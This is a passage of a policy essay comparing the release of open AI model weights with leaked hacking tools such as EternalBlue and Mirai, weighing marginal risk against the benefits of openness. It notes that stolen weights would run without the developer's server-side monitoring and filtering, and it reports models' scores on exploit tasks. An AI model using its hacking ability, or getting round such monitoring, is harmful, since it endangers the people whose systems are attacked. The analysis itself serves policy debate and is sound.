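Lambert has a point, because the leaked hacking tools that caused the most harm did so quickly. WannaCry appeared 28 days after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and DarkSword had a new user within days. If GLM-5.3 had given criminals a comparable advantage, an outbreak could have happened by October. But the absence of attributed attacks is weaker evidence of harmlessness for a model than for an exploit. Analysts could recognise EternalBlue's code inside WannaCry, whereas they could tell that a language model had helped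 to write the botnet TuxBot only because the botnet's developer had left the model's comments in the files. Smaller attacks made with GLM-5.3 could easily have gone unrecognised. Attacks could also come later, since some leaked code took years to reappear.

How much a release adds also depends on which model it is compared with. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 47.7 percentage points more of Moonshot's exploit tasks than Kimi K3, the company's previous open model, a large increase in three months. It added nothing on that test compared with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Moonshot defended the release by saying that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Every developer can make this kind of argument. If ten releases each raise a score by five points, each adds little, but together they add fifty points.

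A leak of a closed model would add more to what is publicly available than most releases do, because the strongest models are closed. For their July tests, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards that run alongside the American closed models. The strongest of these models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Someone who stole the weights would have a model with roughly the same safeguards missing, because the monitoring and filtering systems would stay on the company's servers.

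Even so, the thief's advantage would be temporary. If open models follow closed ones by 4 to 7 months, a leak mainly gives attackers the ability that much sooner. The added harm is what attackers do in those months, plus any harm from abilities that no developer would have published. Mirai's release may also have mainly brought later attacks forward, but a few months matter more when defenders are using them to fix flaws.

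### The case for publishing

Open weights have benefits that a leaked exploit does not. Kapoor and colleagues argue that they let more people decide how a model should behave, help researchers who need to examine or alter a model, and make it easier for small companies to build products. Open weights also reduce society's dependence on a few models, whose faults would otherwise appear everywhere at once. AISI adds that organisations can run an open model without sending their data to anyone, and that some of its safety research requires access to weights.

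Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for openness is preventing an extreme concentration of power. The dispute sharpened in October 2026, after Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, wants American companies to produce more open models, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours caution. Each man's view suits his business, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

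Some of these benefits exist because released weights cannot be recalled. Vonk, who usually recommends running models at home, values that nobody can take such a model away, raise its price or quietly change it. Nobody can take a criminal's copy away either. A developer able to disable every copy could stop misuse, but could also cut off a hospital that depended on the model.

The benefits have limits, several of which Kapoor and colleagues point out. Some research needs the training data as well as the weights, and developers rarely publish the data. Open developers usually don't see how people use their models, which makes the models harder to improve. Openness may also increase competition among companies that build on models while doing little to reduce the concentration of chip-making.

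Advocates of caution can also reply that many benefits do not depend on the dangerous abilities or on immediate publication. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model still scored 65.7 per cent on a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent. A developer can therefore remove such data and still have a strong general model. Moonshot published no programming score for a version that kept the data, so the effect of the removal on programming ability is unknown. But Moonshot argues that defenders benefit from open models with some hacking ability, for example when they check old software that seldom gets a security review.

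The marginal-risk framework can't settle this disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues say it offers no way to weigh benefits against risks, leaves out what society would lose if a developer did not publish, and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of. The last limitation matters more for weights than for an exploit, because a model has many abilities and users may discover some of them only after release.

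### What a decision before publication can control

The argument is right that a published model cannot be centrally recalled. Nobody can retrieve the copies, stop people from sharing them, or switch them all off. But the decision whether to publish matters less than the argument suggests, because it binds only the company that makes it. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, and Z.ai published a model close to it a few months later. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep publishing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that a company such as Moonshot can still sell access to its models after giving away the weights.

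Withholding model weights also works only if nobody steals them. A company that keeps its weights secret is in the position the NSA was in with EternalBlue, because it holds a valuable file that anyone could use if it got out. Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to users it had screened, but they leaked after about a week.

The table compares weights with the two kinds of hacking tool, using EternalBlue and Mirai as the examples.

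| Property | Exploit (EternalBlue) | Malware source code (Mirai) | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders can copy and share it without the maker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware needed | An ordinary computer | An ordinary computer and a server | A laptop for small models, many specialised chips for the largest |
| Adapting it | Needs an understanding of the flaw | Needs modest programming skill | Needs examples and computing time, often for little money |
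| Depends on a particular weakness | Yes, one Windows flaw | Yes, though variants can add others | No |
| Effect of a patch | Stops it on every patched machine | Stops variants that rely on that flaw | Removes one flaw it could have found |
| Depends on a command server | No | Yes | No, unless the user relies on a host |
| Spreads by itself | Only as part of a worm | Nearly, once it is running | No |
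| Leaves a copy with the victim | Yes, in recorded network traffic | Yes, the compiled program | No, only what the attacker made with it |
| Loses value over time | As owners patch or replace machines | As weak devices disappear, which is slow | As better models appear, though its abilities stay the same |
| Uses outside hacking | None | None | Very many |
| What the maker can do beforehand | Report the flaw, guard the file | Keep the code private | Leave material out of training, give defenders early access, guard the file |
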